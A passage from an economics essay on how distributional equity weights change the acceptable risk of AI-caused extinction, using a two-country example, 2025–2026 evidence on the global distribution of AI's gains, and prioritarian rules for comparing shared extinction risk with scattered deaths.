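If the rich country takes the whole gain, its consumption doubles and its utility rises to 6 + ln 2, or 6.69. The world total becomes 21.48. A planner who adds up utilities goes ahead if (1 − δ) × 21.48 is at least 20.79, so the risk cutoff is

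δ* = 1 − 20.79 / 21.48 = 3.2%

The same steps give the cutoffs for three other ways of dividing the money.

| Who receives the $40,000 | Rich person's consumption | Each poor person's consumption | Total utility with AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rich country | $80,000 | $4,000 | 21.48 | 3.2% |
| Everyone, in proportion to consumption | $68,571 | $6,857 | 23.48 | 11.5% |
| Everyone, in equal amounts | $48,000 | $12,000 | 25.37 | 18.0% |
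| The poor country | $40,000 | $14,000 | 25.80 | 19.4% |

The planner would accept six times as much risk for the poor country's gain as for the rich country's. The last two cutoffs are close because equal shares already triple poor people's consumption, and the rich person's $8,000 would add little more.

These results don't depend on the curve staying logarithmic at high incomes. With the joined curve, which is logarithmic up to $40,000 and then levels off, the four cutoffs are 2.3%, 11.0%, 18.0% and 19.4%.

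People thinking only of themselves would set different risk limits from the planner's. If the rich country takes all the gains, the rich person would accept a risk of 10.4% and the poor would accept none. With equal shares, each poor person would accept 22.9% and the rich person only 2.9%, so the planner's cutoff of 18.0% would allow about six times the risk the rich person would accept.

### The same project in unweighted dollars

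An unweighted test starts from what people would pay to survive. That is $240,000 for a year of the rich person's life and about $14,800 for a year of each poor person's, or $299,000 for all five. The $40,000 gain arrives only if people survive, so the test compares (1 − δ) × $40,000 with δ × $299,000. The two are equal at

δ* = 40,000 / (40,000 + 299,000) = 11.8%

This cutoff is the same for all four divisions because the unweighted test values a dollar equally whoever receives it. Counting utility instead lowers the acceptable risk sharply if the rich country takes the gain and raises it if the poor country does. When everyone gains in proportion to what they already have, the two methods give nearly the same cutoff.

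The project is too large for fixed equity weights. If the poor country received the entire $40,000, an analyst who applied its weight of 10 to the full amount would put the cutoff at 32% instead of the correct 19.4%.

### When weighting raises the acceptable risk

For small gains, fixed weights are accurate and lead to a simple rule. Let G be a country's total gain, L the money value of all its people's survival, and w its equity weight. When the gain and the risk are both small, the cutoffs are

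weighted cutoff = Σ w·G / Σ w·L

unweighted cutoff = Σ G / Σ L

Dividing the first by the second gives

weighted cutoff / unweighted cutoff = (Σ w·G / Σ G) / (Σ w·L / Σ L)

The numerator on the right-hand side is the average weight on a dollar of gains, and the denominator is the average weight on a dollar of losses. Weighting raises the acceptable risk if the average weight on gains is larger.

With two countries, the rule depends only on shares. If the poor country receives a share s of the gains and bears a share k of the money-valued losses, the ratio is

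[1 + s(w − 1)] / [1 + k(w − 1)]

For any w above one, this exceeds one exactly when s is greater than k. In the example, the four poor people's survival is worth about $59,000 of the $299,000 total, so k is about 20%. Weighting therefore raises the acceptable risk only if the poor country gets more than about a fifth of the gains.

That is a low threshold for a country with four-fifths of the people and 29% of consumption. It is low because the value of survival falls faster than income on this curve, so the poor country's share of the losses is smaller than its share of consumption.

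The break-even share rises to about 30% for the full $40,000 project because later dollars help their recipients less than the first ones did, which the unweighted test ignores. The proportional division gives the poor country 29%, so its cutoff is slightly below 11.8%, even though 29% is well above the break-even share for small gains.

Hahn and Muller (2023), in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, derive a similar condition for public goods such as clean air: whether weighting calls for more or less of the good depends on who pays for it as well as on the weights. Protection from an AI catastrophe is also a public good, and part of its cost is the income people forgo by holding AI back. Weighting favours more caution if nearly all of that income would have gone to the rich, because they then pay for the caution, and less if it would have gone to the poor.

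### Higher values of η

The break-even share stays at 20% whatever η is, as long as the money values of survival don't change. But η strongly affects how far weighting moves the cutoff in either direction. The table shows this effect for a small gain that goes entirely to one country.

| η | Weight on the poor country's dollars | If the rich country gains | If the poor country gains |
|---|---|---|---|
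| 0.5 | 3.2 | divided by 1.4 | multiplied by 2.2 |
| 1 | 10 | divided by 2.8 | multiplied by 3.6 |
| 1.4 | 25 | divided by 5.8 | multiplied by 4.4 |
| 2 | 100 | divided by 20.6 | multiplied by 4.9 |

At η = 1, for example, the average weight on losses is 80% × 1 + 20% × 10 = 2.8. If all the gains go to the rich country, each dollar gained has a weight of 1, so weighting divides the cutoff by 2.8. Each dollar has a weight of 10 if the gains all go to the poor country, which multiplies the cutoff by 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6.

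However high η rises, the multiplier for the poor country's gains cannot exceed about 5, because the same weights also increase the value of poor people's lives. The divisor for the rich country's gains, however, has no upper limit. A more egalitarian planner is therefore much less willing to accept AI that enriches only the rich country, but only slightly more willing to accept AI that enriches the poor one.

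Common estimates of η cover most of the range where the divisor grows fastest. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) cites a recent meta-analysis that suggests values from 1.2 to 2.0. Over that range, the divisor for the rich country's gains rises from 3.9 to 20.6, while the multiplier for the poor country's gains rises only from 4.0 to 4.9.

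Acland, who worked on the Food and Drug Administration's 2024 analysis, the first distributionally weighted one to appear in the Federal Register, recommends limiting weights to between 0.2 for the richest people and 5 for the poorest. Acland warns that without these limits, effects on a few very poor people could outweigh everything else and discredit the method. With a cap of 5, the factors in the example shrink to 1.8 and 2.8. But a cap designed for American households is harder to defend across countries. Acland's applies below about $14,000 a year, so an extra dollar would count the same for someone on $4,000 as for someone on $14,000.

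### Why η = 1.4 doesn't fit the survival values

The row for η = 1.4 combines a weight of 25 with a poor person's survival value of $14,800 from the logarithmic curve. After weighting, a year of a poor person's life is worth about $371,000, 55% more than a year of the rich person's. No single utility curve gives that result, as with the EPA's and OMB's figures earlier, but deliberately giving priority to the worse off could.

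Someone who wants a single curve has to recalculate the survival values. At γ = 1.4, Jones's formula for the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, is

v(c) = 8.5 × c^0.4 − 2.5

The constant 8.5 makes v equal to 6 at $40,000. At $4,000, v is only 0.88, compared with 3.7 on the logarithmic curve, so the poor country bears less than 6% of the money-valued losses. Weighting divides the cutoff for a small gain to the rich country by 2.3, compared with 5.8 when v follows the logarithmic curve. It multiplies the cutoff for a small gain to the poor country by 10.7, compared with 4.4. For the full project, the four utility cutoffs become 3.9%, 26.5%, 38.0% and 40.0%.

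These last figures look too favourable to AI, because poor people's survival has so little value on the curve. A v of 0.88 is below Rosen's minimum of 1. Keeping the survival values fixed is inconsistent with a single curve, but may be closer to how people in poor countries value their lives.

### The break-even share with other values of life

The break-even share equals the poor country's share of the money-valued losses, so it depends directly on what a poor person's survival is worth.

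| How the analyst values a year of life | Value for each poor person | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| One utility curve with γ = 1.4 | about $3,500 | 6% |
| Logarithmic utility | about $14,800 | 20% |
| Six times own consumption | $24,000 | 29% |
| Value falls more slowly than income (elasticity 0.55) | about $67,600 | 53% |
| The same dollar value for everyone | $240,000 | 80% |

The third and fourth rows use income elasticities from *Income elasticity of global values of a statistical life*, an analysis of surveys that asked people about paying for safety. It estimates an elasticity of about 1.0 in lower-income countries and 0.55 in richer ones. The example spans both groups, so either figure is only approximate for an income drop from $40,000 to $4,000. Both give a break-even share above the 20% from the logarithmic curve.

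If each person's loss is given the same value in both countries, the poor country's share of the losses equals its share of the population, 80%, whatever that value is. Weighting then raises the cutoff only if the poor country receives more than 80% of the gains, and it makes no difference if everyone gets an equal amount. For a small gain, weighting raises the cutoff by only about a fifth if the whole gain goes to the poor country, but divides it by 8.2 if the whole gain goes to the rich country.

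But this version weights lives that already have equal values. At η = 1, a poor person's death counts as ten times as bad as a rich person's, which few supporters of a common value intend. Adler also objects that constant values have no theoretical basis.

Courard-Hauri and Lauer, in *Taking All Men Are Created Equal Seriously*, offer a better way to treat lives equally. They argue that poorer people pay less for safety because money is worth more to them, and that the difference isn't a measure of how much they value their own lives. The equity weights should therefore cancel the gap in willingness to pay, as they do when everyone values a year of life at six times their consumption and η is 1. The break-even share is then 29%, the poor country's share of consumption. This seems the best figure for someone who wants lives to count equally and income gains to count by how much they help.

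The poor might sometimes still prefer the common dollar value. Hahn and Muller show that a low-income group can be better off when the government uses an average value of life instead of the group's own lower value, as long as the group pays little of the cost. If AI's gains would go to the rich country, the poor lose almost nothing from caution, and a high value for their lives protects them. But if the gains would go to the poor, the same value could lead the government to reject a project they want.

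### Unequal gains inside each country

So far, everyone within a country has had the same income and received the same share of the gain. Suppose instead that 1% of the people in one country receive the entire gain from the project. Each country now has millions of people, with the same average incomes and relative populations as before.

| Who receives the gain | Shared equally within the country | Taken by 1% of its people |
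|---|---|---|
| The rich country | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| The poor country | 19.4% | 1.1% |

In the rich country, each winner gets an extra $4 million a year. This multiplies their consumption by 101 but raises their utility by only 4.6 units, and 99 out of 100 people get nothing. Concentrating the gains can also reverse the ranking of the two countries. The planner would accept a 3.2% risk for a gain shared throughout the rich country, but only a 1.1% risk for a gain that goes to a small elite in the poor country.

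People also start with different incomes. Suppose that one in 20 people in the poor country consumes $42,000 a year and the rest consume $2,000. The average is still $4,000, so a country-level analysis would give everyone a weight of 10 and conclude that a small gain there multiplies the cutoff by 3.6. At η = 1, though, the elite's correct weight is slightly below 1 and everyone else's is 20. The effect now depends on who gets the money:

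- If the elite gets it all, weighting divides the cutoff by 2.5.
- If people gain in proportion to their consumption, weighting multiplies it by 4.2.
- If everyone there gets the same amount, weighting multiplies it by 8.0.

The country average has the wrong sign in the first case and is much too low in the third. Acland identifies both errors in American policy analysis, where agencies often sort people into broad income groups. Using the weight at a group's average income understates the average weight of its members, because weights rise steeply at low incomes. Assuming that a policy affects everyone in the group equally adds another error, upward or downward, if the effect is larger at one end of the group's income range.

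Hahn and Muller examined a proposal to tighten the US limit on fine-particle pollution from 12 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. They found that, with income weights and income-adjusted values of life, grouping households differently could change the sign of the net benefits and so decide whether the policy passes. When each household had its own weight, the poorest 0.01% of households received 66% of the weighted net benefits. Hahn and Muller call this the "dictator paradox", since a method meant to promote fairness lets a tiny group determine the outcome. Analysts of AI would therefore need data on people within each country, along with some limit on the weights given to the very poorest.

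In *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues added income differences within regions to an established climate model. The optimal emissions cuts were deeper when damage fell more heavily on the poor. For AI, weighting by income within countries could raise or lower the acceptable risk, because the gains may go to poor people or to a rich minority in a poor country.

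One country's domestic policy can also affect what is best for the whole world. In the model from *The social cost of carbon and inequality*, the global carbon cost tends to rise if even one country fails to compensate its low-income households for disproportionate damage. The acceptable risk from AI could similarly depend on domestic taxes. In the example, sharing the gain across the rich country instead of leaving it to 1% of its people raises the cutoff for everyone from 0.2% to 3.2%.

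### When AI makes the poor country poorer

AI could raise the world's total income while lowering incomes in the poor country. The total gain is still $40,000 if the rich country gains $40,000 plus whatever the poor country loses.

| Fall in the poor country's consumption | Rich country's gain | Risk cutoff counting utility | Unweighted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 3.2% | 11.8% |
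| 5% | $40,800 | 2.3% | 11.8% |
| 10% | $41,600 | 1.4% | 11.8% |
| 16.6% | $42,655 | 0% | 11.8% |

When each poor person loses 16.6% of their consumption, or about $660 a year, the utility cutoff falls to zero. The planner would then reject the project even if it carried no extinction risk, although world consumption rises by 71%. The project would still pass the unweighted test with an extinction risk of more than one in nine.

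The poor country's loss in this case is about 6 cents for every dollar the rich country gains. For small changes, the corresponding figure is 10 cents at η = 1 and 4 cents at η = 1.4. A modest loss among the poor can therefore outweigh a large gain among the rich, unless the rich share some of that gain.

Economists have described several ways such losses could happen. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models AI as a doubling in the productivity of "robots", a kind of capital that can replace workers. Rich countries use more robots because their wages are higher, so they gain more. In the simplest version, both regions end up with higher output. In a version with two goods, robots replace only unskilled workers, who make most of the poor region's exports. The price of those exports falls, and the region's output can fall permanently.

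Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, extend the concern to countries that export natural resources. If AI lets factories use fewer raw materials, demand for those exports falls. A government can in principle tax the winners from a new technology within its own country to compensate the losers there. But when the country as a whole loses, its winners don't gain enough for the tax to cover the losses.

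A country can also lose income by using AI that foreigners own. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, gives the example of an accounting firm that replaces local staff with a foreign AI agent. Its customers are still local, but part of what they pay now goes abroad, and the country has to earn that money through exports. In Levy Yeyati's model, national income falls by about 14% if foreign agents take a tenth of the revenue from local services and exporters produce no more than before. This assumes that 30% of spending goes on tradable goods and 50% on local services.

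Cheaper services can offset some of this loss, depending on how the AI supplier and its customers divide the savings. Using accounts for Brazil, Levy Yeyati estimates that if suppliers keep more than about 15% of the savings, wider use of agents in local services reduces the value of the country's output after paying for the agents, however cheap they are to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66%, because agents can help them sell more abroad. Both figures apply when wages have already fallen as low as workers will accept. The model doesn't measure the actual split.

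A country could lose income even if it hardly uses AI. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that automation in rich countries could reduce the wages that migrants send home. In some countries, these remittances equal at least 10% of national output.

The loss that matters for the cutoff is the fall in poor people's consumption, which may be smaller or larger than the fall in national output. In the simplest model by Alonso and colleagues, the poor region's output falls for a time because its savers invest in robots abroad, but the returns later let them consume more. In Levy Yeyati's model, cheaper services can raise consumption while income falls. Lost remittances, by contrast, reduce what families can buy without directly reducing what their country produces. An analyst who applied equity weights to changes in national output could therefore misjudge both the poor country's gain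 or loss and the acceptable risk.

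## Where AI's gains had gone by 2026

In the two-country example, equity weights raise the acceptable risk only if the poor country receives more than about a fifth of AI's gains. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of whether poor countries were receiving that much. AI can make a country richer or poorer through profits and share prices, faster work, cheaper or better services, and changes in jobs and exports. Researchers have measured some of these effects far better than others, and the effects of the services that might help poor people most are the hardest to measure.

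### Profits and asset values

Data on who owns AI's profits in each country are scarce, so the location of investment is the nearest substitute. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the biggest American AI companies were likely to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's yearly output. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports that emerging and developing economies had less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity in mid-2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

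The location of a company or data centre is only a rough guide to who owns it. A pension fund in Chile can hold shares in an American company, and an American company can own a data centre in Malaysia. But poor households own few shares of any kind, so rising share prices do almost nothing for them directly. The gains are also provisional, because share prices reflect profits that companies have yet to earn. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that an International Monetary Fund (IMF) official listed an AI-related fall in stock markets among the risks to the world economy.

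### Productivity from using AI

There is much more evidence on who uses AI. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used it, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). In the second half of 2025, the shares were 24.7% and 14.1%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), so the gap widened from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points. Most users still live in poorer countries because most of the world's people live there. According to *The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report from the United Nations Development Programme, developing countries have nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users, but use is close to 5% in many low-income countries.

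Differences between countries are larger in Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its AI model, Claude. In September 2025, Singapore's use was 4.6 times the level expected from its working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. A country with 1% higher income per head had about 0.7% more use per head. On that relationship, a country with a tenth of another's income per head would have about a fifth of its use per head.

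In January 2026, Anthropic reported that income per head still explained most of the differences in AI use between countries. Strauss (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that this doesn't hold among middle-income countries. Language also affects use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after allowing for income and internet access, use was low in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages offer AI developers little text.

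People can use AI a great deal and still gain little. In Kenya, researchers gave small businesses an AI assistant on WhatsApp that advised them on stock, customers and marketing. According to the World Bank, only owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. The time AI saves also varies with the type of work. A conversation with AI about modifying software saves an estimated 3.2 hours, compared with an estimated 0.3 hours for one about answering a customer's question.

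Those estimates come from Fan and Nguyen (2026), *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper that tries to put a dollar value on AI use. Fan and Nguyen matched a sample of a million Claude conversations from one week in February 2026 to occupational tasks. They multiplied the conversations by the hours saved on each task, valued each hour at the local wage for that occupation, and scaled the result up to all AI services. The total for 86 countries was $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of their combined output.

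High-income countries had received 96% of AI's gains by 2026. The time saved was worth 4.2% of output there, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. The gap arose mainly because people in high-income countries saved far more time. Low wages explain little of it, because countries with low wages also have low output. Equity weights with η = 1 count a gain by its share of the recipient's income. That share was about 40 times as large in high-income countries as in low-income ones, so these weights couldn't close the gap.

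Within poor countries, the gains went mostly to the best-paid workers. Fan and Nguyen measure this with an index that is zero when each occupation's gains match its share of employment, and approaches one when the top occupations get everything. The index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up fewer than 5% of workers. The pattern was starting to change, with the index falling in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025 and in 53 of 110 over the next three months.

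The $2.7 trillion is a rough estimate. It relies on Claude's own estimates of the hours saved, and people may not turn the time they save into output. Other reasonable assumptions about the size of the AI market give figures from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The estimate excludes China because Anthropic doesn't operate there.

Fan and Nguyen also assume that each country's share of all AI conversations equals its share of Claude conversations, which is a more serious problem for comparisons between countries. ChatGPT seems to have spread more widely than Claude. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries account for 40% of its use and low-income countries for less than 1%. If each conversation saves the same time everywhere, and users in middle-income countries earn a tenth to a fifth as much as users in rich countries, middle-income countries would receive 6% to 12% of the gains.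 Fan and Nguyen's estimate leaves roughly 4% for all poorer countries combined.

### Cheaper and better services

Measures of output and time saved don't capture what AI does for someone who previously had no teacher or doctor to ask. In Ghana, an AI tutor called Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. The World Bank reports that students who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at about $5 per student. In a randomized trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. A phone app called Nuru diagnosed diseased leaves better than the agricultural officers who advise farmers.

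Unweighted cost-benefit analysis gives these services little value because poor families can't pay much for them. Equity weights would probably add more to AI's measured benefits through these services than through any other channel.

Most of the evidence still comes from small projects. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. PROMPTS changed what mothers knew and did, but that isn't yet evidence of healthier children. A national programme would also have to reach places that a pilot can avoid. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular electricity, and a tutor that works by text message is much less useful in a region where 89% of 10-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text.

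### Jobs and exports

Poor countries have fewer office jobs for AI to replace. Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). It could make workers more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in the first group and 18.7% in the second. But these figures describe the tasks people do now, and a country can also lose jobs when its foreign customers automate.

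Outsourced call centres, data processing and back-office work have created jobs in India and the Philippines, and employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines alone. As AI improves at this work, companies in rich countries may need fewer workers abroad, according to the World Bank.

AI could also help these workers keep their jobs by making them more productive. The World Bank reports that customer-support agents in the Philippines who had an AI assistant became 15% more productive on average. But in India, the arrival of generative AI reduced monthly job postings, especially entry-level ones, in the white-collar occupations where it is most likely to replace people.

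Evidence on how AI affects outsourcing is mixed. One large freelance platform reported that jobs sent to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. The World Bank also cites studies that found no measurable effect and others suggesting that AI could increase outsourcing. The losses so far look real but limited, though they could still count heavily in an equity-weighted total if they fall on poor workers.

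The largest visible gains outside the United States have gone to countries that make AI hardware. In the first quarter of 2026, growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). Developing countries account for about half of world exports of products for building AI systems, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand.

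Hardly any of AI's gains reach the poorest countries. By October 2026, 32 economies accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. AI was only part of the reason, because a war in the Middle East had also raised energy prices. Countries that import energy and sell little to the AI industry, many of them low-income, fared worst, with higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes (Xinhua, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026).

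### Projections for the next ten years

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, put AI into the IMF's model of the world economy. They start with an assumed productivity gain for a benchmark country and adjust it for each region:

regional gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark country) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could strongly affect. Preparedness is an index covering digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access measures how freely a region can get AI technology, and is 1 everywhere in the main scenarios. Over ten years, productivity in the United States rises by 4.3% in the high case and 1.5% in the low case. Investment and trade then add to the effect on output.

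| Country group | Share of world output | Rise in output after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 18.2% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 16.8% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies, mainly in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 7.1% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies, mainly in Asia | 8.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
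| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world, mostly low-income | 5.5% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Multiplying each group's gain by its share of world output shows how the total gain is divided. In the high case, advanced economies receive about 71% of the total and China about 14%. The low-income group receives 1%, and together with the rest of the world it receives about 4%.

Poor countries do worse largely because of the model's inputs. Their preparedness score is 0.35, against 0.77 for the United States, and a lower score directly reduces the productivity gain in the formula. When Cerutti and colleagues raised the score of every emerging and low-income country to that of the best-prepared country in its group, the gap narrowed but didn't close. When they halved access for these countries, excluding China, growth was about one percentage point lower over the decade, and the effect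 on the United States became more than three times as large as the effect on low-income countries.

The model also leaves out foreign ownership, so every country keeps the profits from the AI it uses. It therefore can't represent Levy Yeyati's example of an accounting firm that replaces local staff with a foreign AI agent. The projections are probably too high for countries that will rent most of their AI from abroad.

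Other projections point the same way. The World Bank expects AI's productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones, and attributes about two-thirds of the gap to faster adoption. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, emphasizes that poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most.

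A separate set of World Bank scenarios, published in June 2026, assumes the same productivity gains in rich and poor countries. The World Bank calls these scenarios upper-bound illustrations and considers equal gains especially optimistic for developing countries. In the most dramatic scenario, worldwide productivity grows by about 2.7% a year, compared with 0.8% without AI.

### Catching up or falling further behind

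The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, nevertheless calls AI a lifeline for developing economies. The argument is that a country with few doctors, teachers or agricultural advisers gains more from a passable AI substitute than a country with plenty. It doesn't need to build the technology, because people can reach a large model through a voice call or text message on a basic phone. Local developers can also download and adapt open-weight models. SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, sometimes performs better in those languages than the largest global models. The World Bank says developing countries could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments act quickly.

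Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need to use AI, according to Microsoft. The supply of free models may also shrink, because the share of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020. Many poor countries have grown richer because factories moved there for the low wages, but factories will have less reason to move if robots learn to do complex manual work. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, expects AI to begin an era of rising inequality between countries after 50 years of convergence (Khaleej Times, *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns*, 2025).

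The two sides are partly talking about different things. Gill's best evidence concerns learning and health, where a cheap service can greatly improve someone's life without much effect on national income. The case for divergence is mostly about income, where the evidence so far favours it. But a wider income gap doesn't settle how equity weights affect the acceptable risk, because poor countries can fall further behind and still gain enough for weighting to favour AI.

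### Whether poor countries gain enough

The break-even share of about a fifth applies only to the invented two-country world. For real countries, percentage gains are easier to compare. If logarithmic utility sets the value of life at 3.7 years' consumption in the poor country and 6 in the rich one, weighting raises the acceptable risk when the poor country's percentage gain is more than 62% (3.7/6) of the rich country's. If the value of life is proportional to income, the poor country's percentage gain must be larger than the rich country's, so the break-even share equals the poor country's share of output.

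The table applies both rules, treating poorer countries as if they all had a tenth of rich countries' income.

| Estimate | Poorer countries' share of output | Their share of AI's gains | Break-even share, logarithmic utility | Break-even share, value of life proportional to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case | 39% | 29% | 29% | 39% |
| The same, leaving out China | 27% | 18% | 19% | 27% |
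| The same, leaving out China, with limited access | 27% | about 12% | 19% | 27% |
| World Bank, most optimistic scenario | 39% | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| Fan and Nguyen, time saved in early 2026 | 22% | 4% | 15% | 22% |

The World Bank row uses the output shares from Cerutti and colleagues. In the IMF model's main scenario, poorer countries' share of the gains is almost exactly the lower break-even share, and it would drop below that if a tenth of their gains went abroad as profits. Their share is well below it in the other scenarios and in the data on actual use. In Fan and Nguyen's row, it would still be too low at 12%, the highest figure from the ChatGPT comparison.

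The effect varies as much as the shares do. At η = 1, with a weight of 10 on poorer countries, the IMF model's main scenario implies that weighting either leaves the acceptable risk almost unchanged or cuts it by up to about a fifth. Fan and Nguyen's estimate implies a cut of roughly 40% to 55%. The true cuts are probably larger, because a weight of 10 is too high for the well-paid professionals who receive most of the gains in poor countries.

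If AI's gains are distributed as they were in 2026, equity weights give the world a reason to accept less risk from AI, or at least no reason to accept more. That conclusion is based on income from AI that people used mainly for office work and software, and it leaves out most of the value of free tutoring and medical advice, which could matter more to poor people than anything in the table. An AI capable enough to pose a serious risk of extinction might also do manual work, invent cheap medicines or concentrate ownership much further. Any of these could move poor countries' share of the gains far from its 2026 level, and current data give little indication of whether it would rise or fall.

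## A shared risk of extinction compared with scattered deaths

The acceptable risk may depend on whether AI would cause extinction or kill only some people, as well as on who receives the gains. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of people. At the end of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones explains that each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases, but adds that many people instinctively see the two differently, and that allowing for this could lower the acceptable risk.

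A commenter on Bostrom's paper used this equivalence to object. If a life expectancy of 1,400 years outweighs a 97% risk of extinction, as in Bostrom's simplest model, it would also be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live that long. The commenter expected almost everyone to find that horrible, and argued that the 97% risk of extinction is even worse because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

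Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology proceed, even if the numbers match. He added that some egalitarians would object to a lottery because it leaves very unequal results, even though it gives everyone the same chance. On that view, the scattered deaths are worse than the shared risk of extinction.

### Judging prospects or results

Prioritarians can give extra weight to the worse off by transforming each person's well-being with a function, g, that flattens as well-being rises, and then adding up the transformed values. When the future is uncertain, the planner must also choose whether to apply g to each person's expected well-being or to the well-being they end up with.

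Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, compare the two approaches. An ex ante prioritarian works out each person's expected well-being and then applies the curve:

ex ante value = Σᵢ g( Σₛ pₛ·uᵢₛ )

Here uᵢₛ is the well-being of person i in outcome s, and pₛ is the probability of that outcome. An ex post prioritarian applies the curve to what people actually end up with, and then averages over the outcomes:

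ex post value = Σₛ pₛ · Σᵢ g(uᵢₛ)

In an example from Adler and Treich, two outcomes are equally likely and the planner chooses between two policies.

| | Policy A: outcome 1 | Policy A: outcome 2 | Policy A: average | Policy B: outcome 1 | Policy B: outcome 2 | Policy B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 20 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 80 | 45 |
| Second person | 80 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 20 | 55 |

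An ex ante prioritarian chooses policy B because it gives the two people more equal prospects, while an ex post prioritarian chooses policy A because its results are more equal whichever outcome occurs. Two countries with similar chances of winning a race to control AI would be much like the people under policy B, because their prospects would be nearly equal but one would end up far ahead.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015), in *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, propose another rule. For each outcome, the planner finds the equally distributed equivalent, here a level of well-being instead of consumption, and then averages these levels over the outcomes:

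expected equivalent = Σₛ pₛ · g⁻¹( (1/n) Σᵢ g(uᵢₛ) )

The function g⁻¹ reverses the curve, turning the result back into ordinary well-being. If everyone has the same fate in each outcome, the curve and its reverse cancel out, and the planner takes the same risks that people would take for themselves. Fleurbaey and Zuber argue that without g⁻¹, the planner would paternalistically impose more caution than anyone wants.

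Fleurbaey and Zuber derive their rule from several conditions, one of which is that society should follow a unanimous preference when everyone shares the same fate. They reject the stronger condition that it should always do so. People might all accept a gamble that is sure to produce some losers, but only because nobody knows yet who the losers will be. Once they find out, they no longer all agree. That can't happen with a risk of extinction, because everyone wins or loses together.

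### The same 10% chance of dying

Suppose that everyone has a well-being of 6, that death has a well-being of 0, and that g is the square root function. The shared risk is a 10% chance that everyone dies. With scattered deaths, exactly 10% of people die, selected at random.

Each person's expected well-being is 5.4 in both cases, so an ex ante prioritarian is indifferent. An ex post prioritarian is indifferent too, since the average value per person is 0.9 × √6 either way. A planner who uses the expected equivalent prefers the shared risk, because its value is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, compared with (0.9 × √6)² = 4.86 for the scattered deaths.

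To compare the rules on one scale, the table shows the level of well-being that would be as good as each gamble if everyone had it for certain.

| Rule | Shared risk | Scattered deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Expected equivalent | 5.4 | 4.86 |

The expected equivalent falls to 4.86 because scattered deaths leave the living at 6 and the dead at 0, and the planner dislikes that inequality. Extinction creates no such inequality because everyone dies. This planner would accept up to a 19% risk of extinction to avoid the certain death of 10% of people.

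When two people each have an even chance of a well-being of 0 or 1, Fleurbaey and Zuber find it natural to prefer that both get the same result rather than one getting 1 and the other 0. If 0 means death, this implies that a coin toss that kills both people or neither is better than one that decides which of them dies. Many people would surely prefer the second coin toss.

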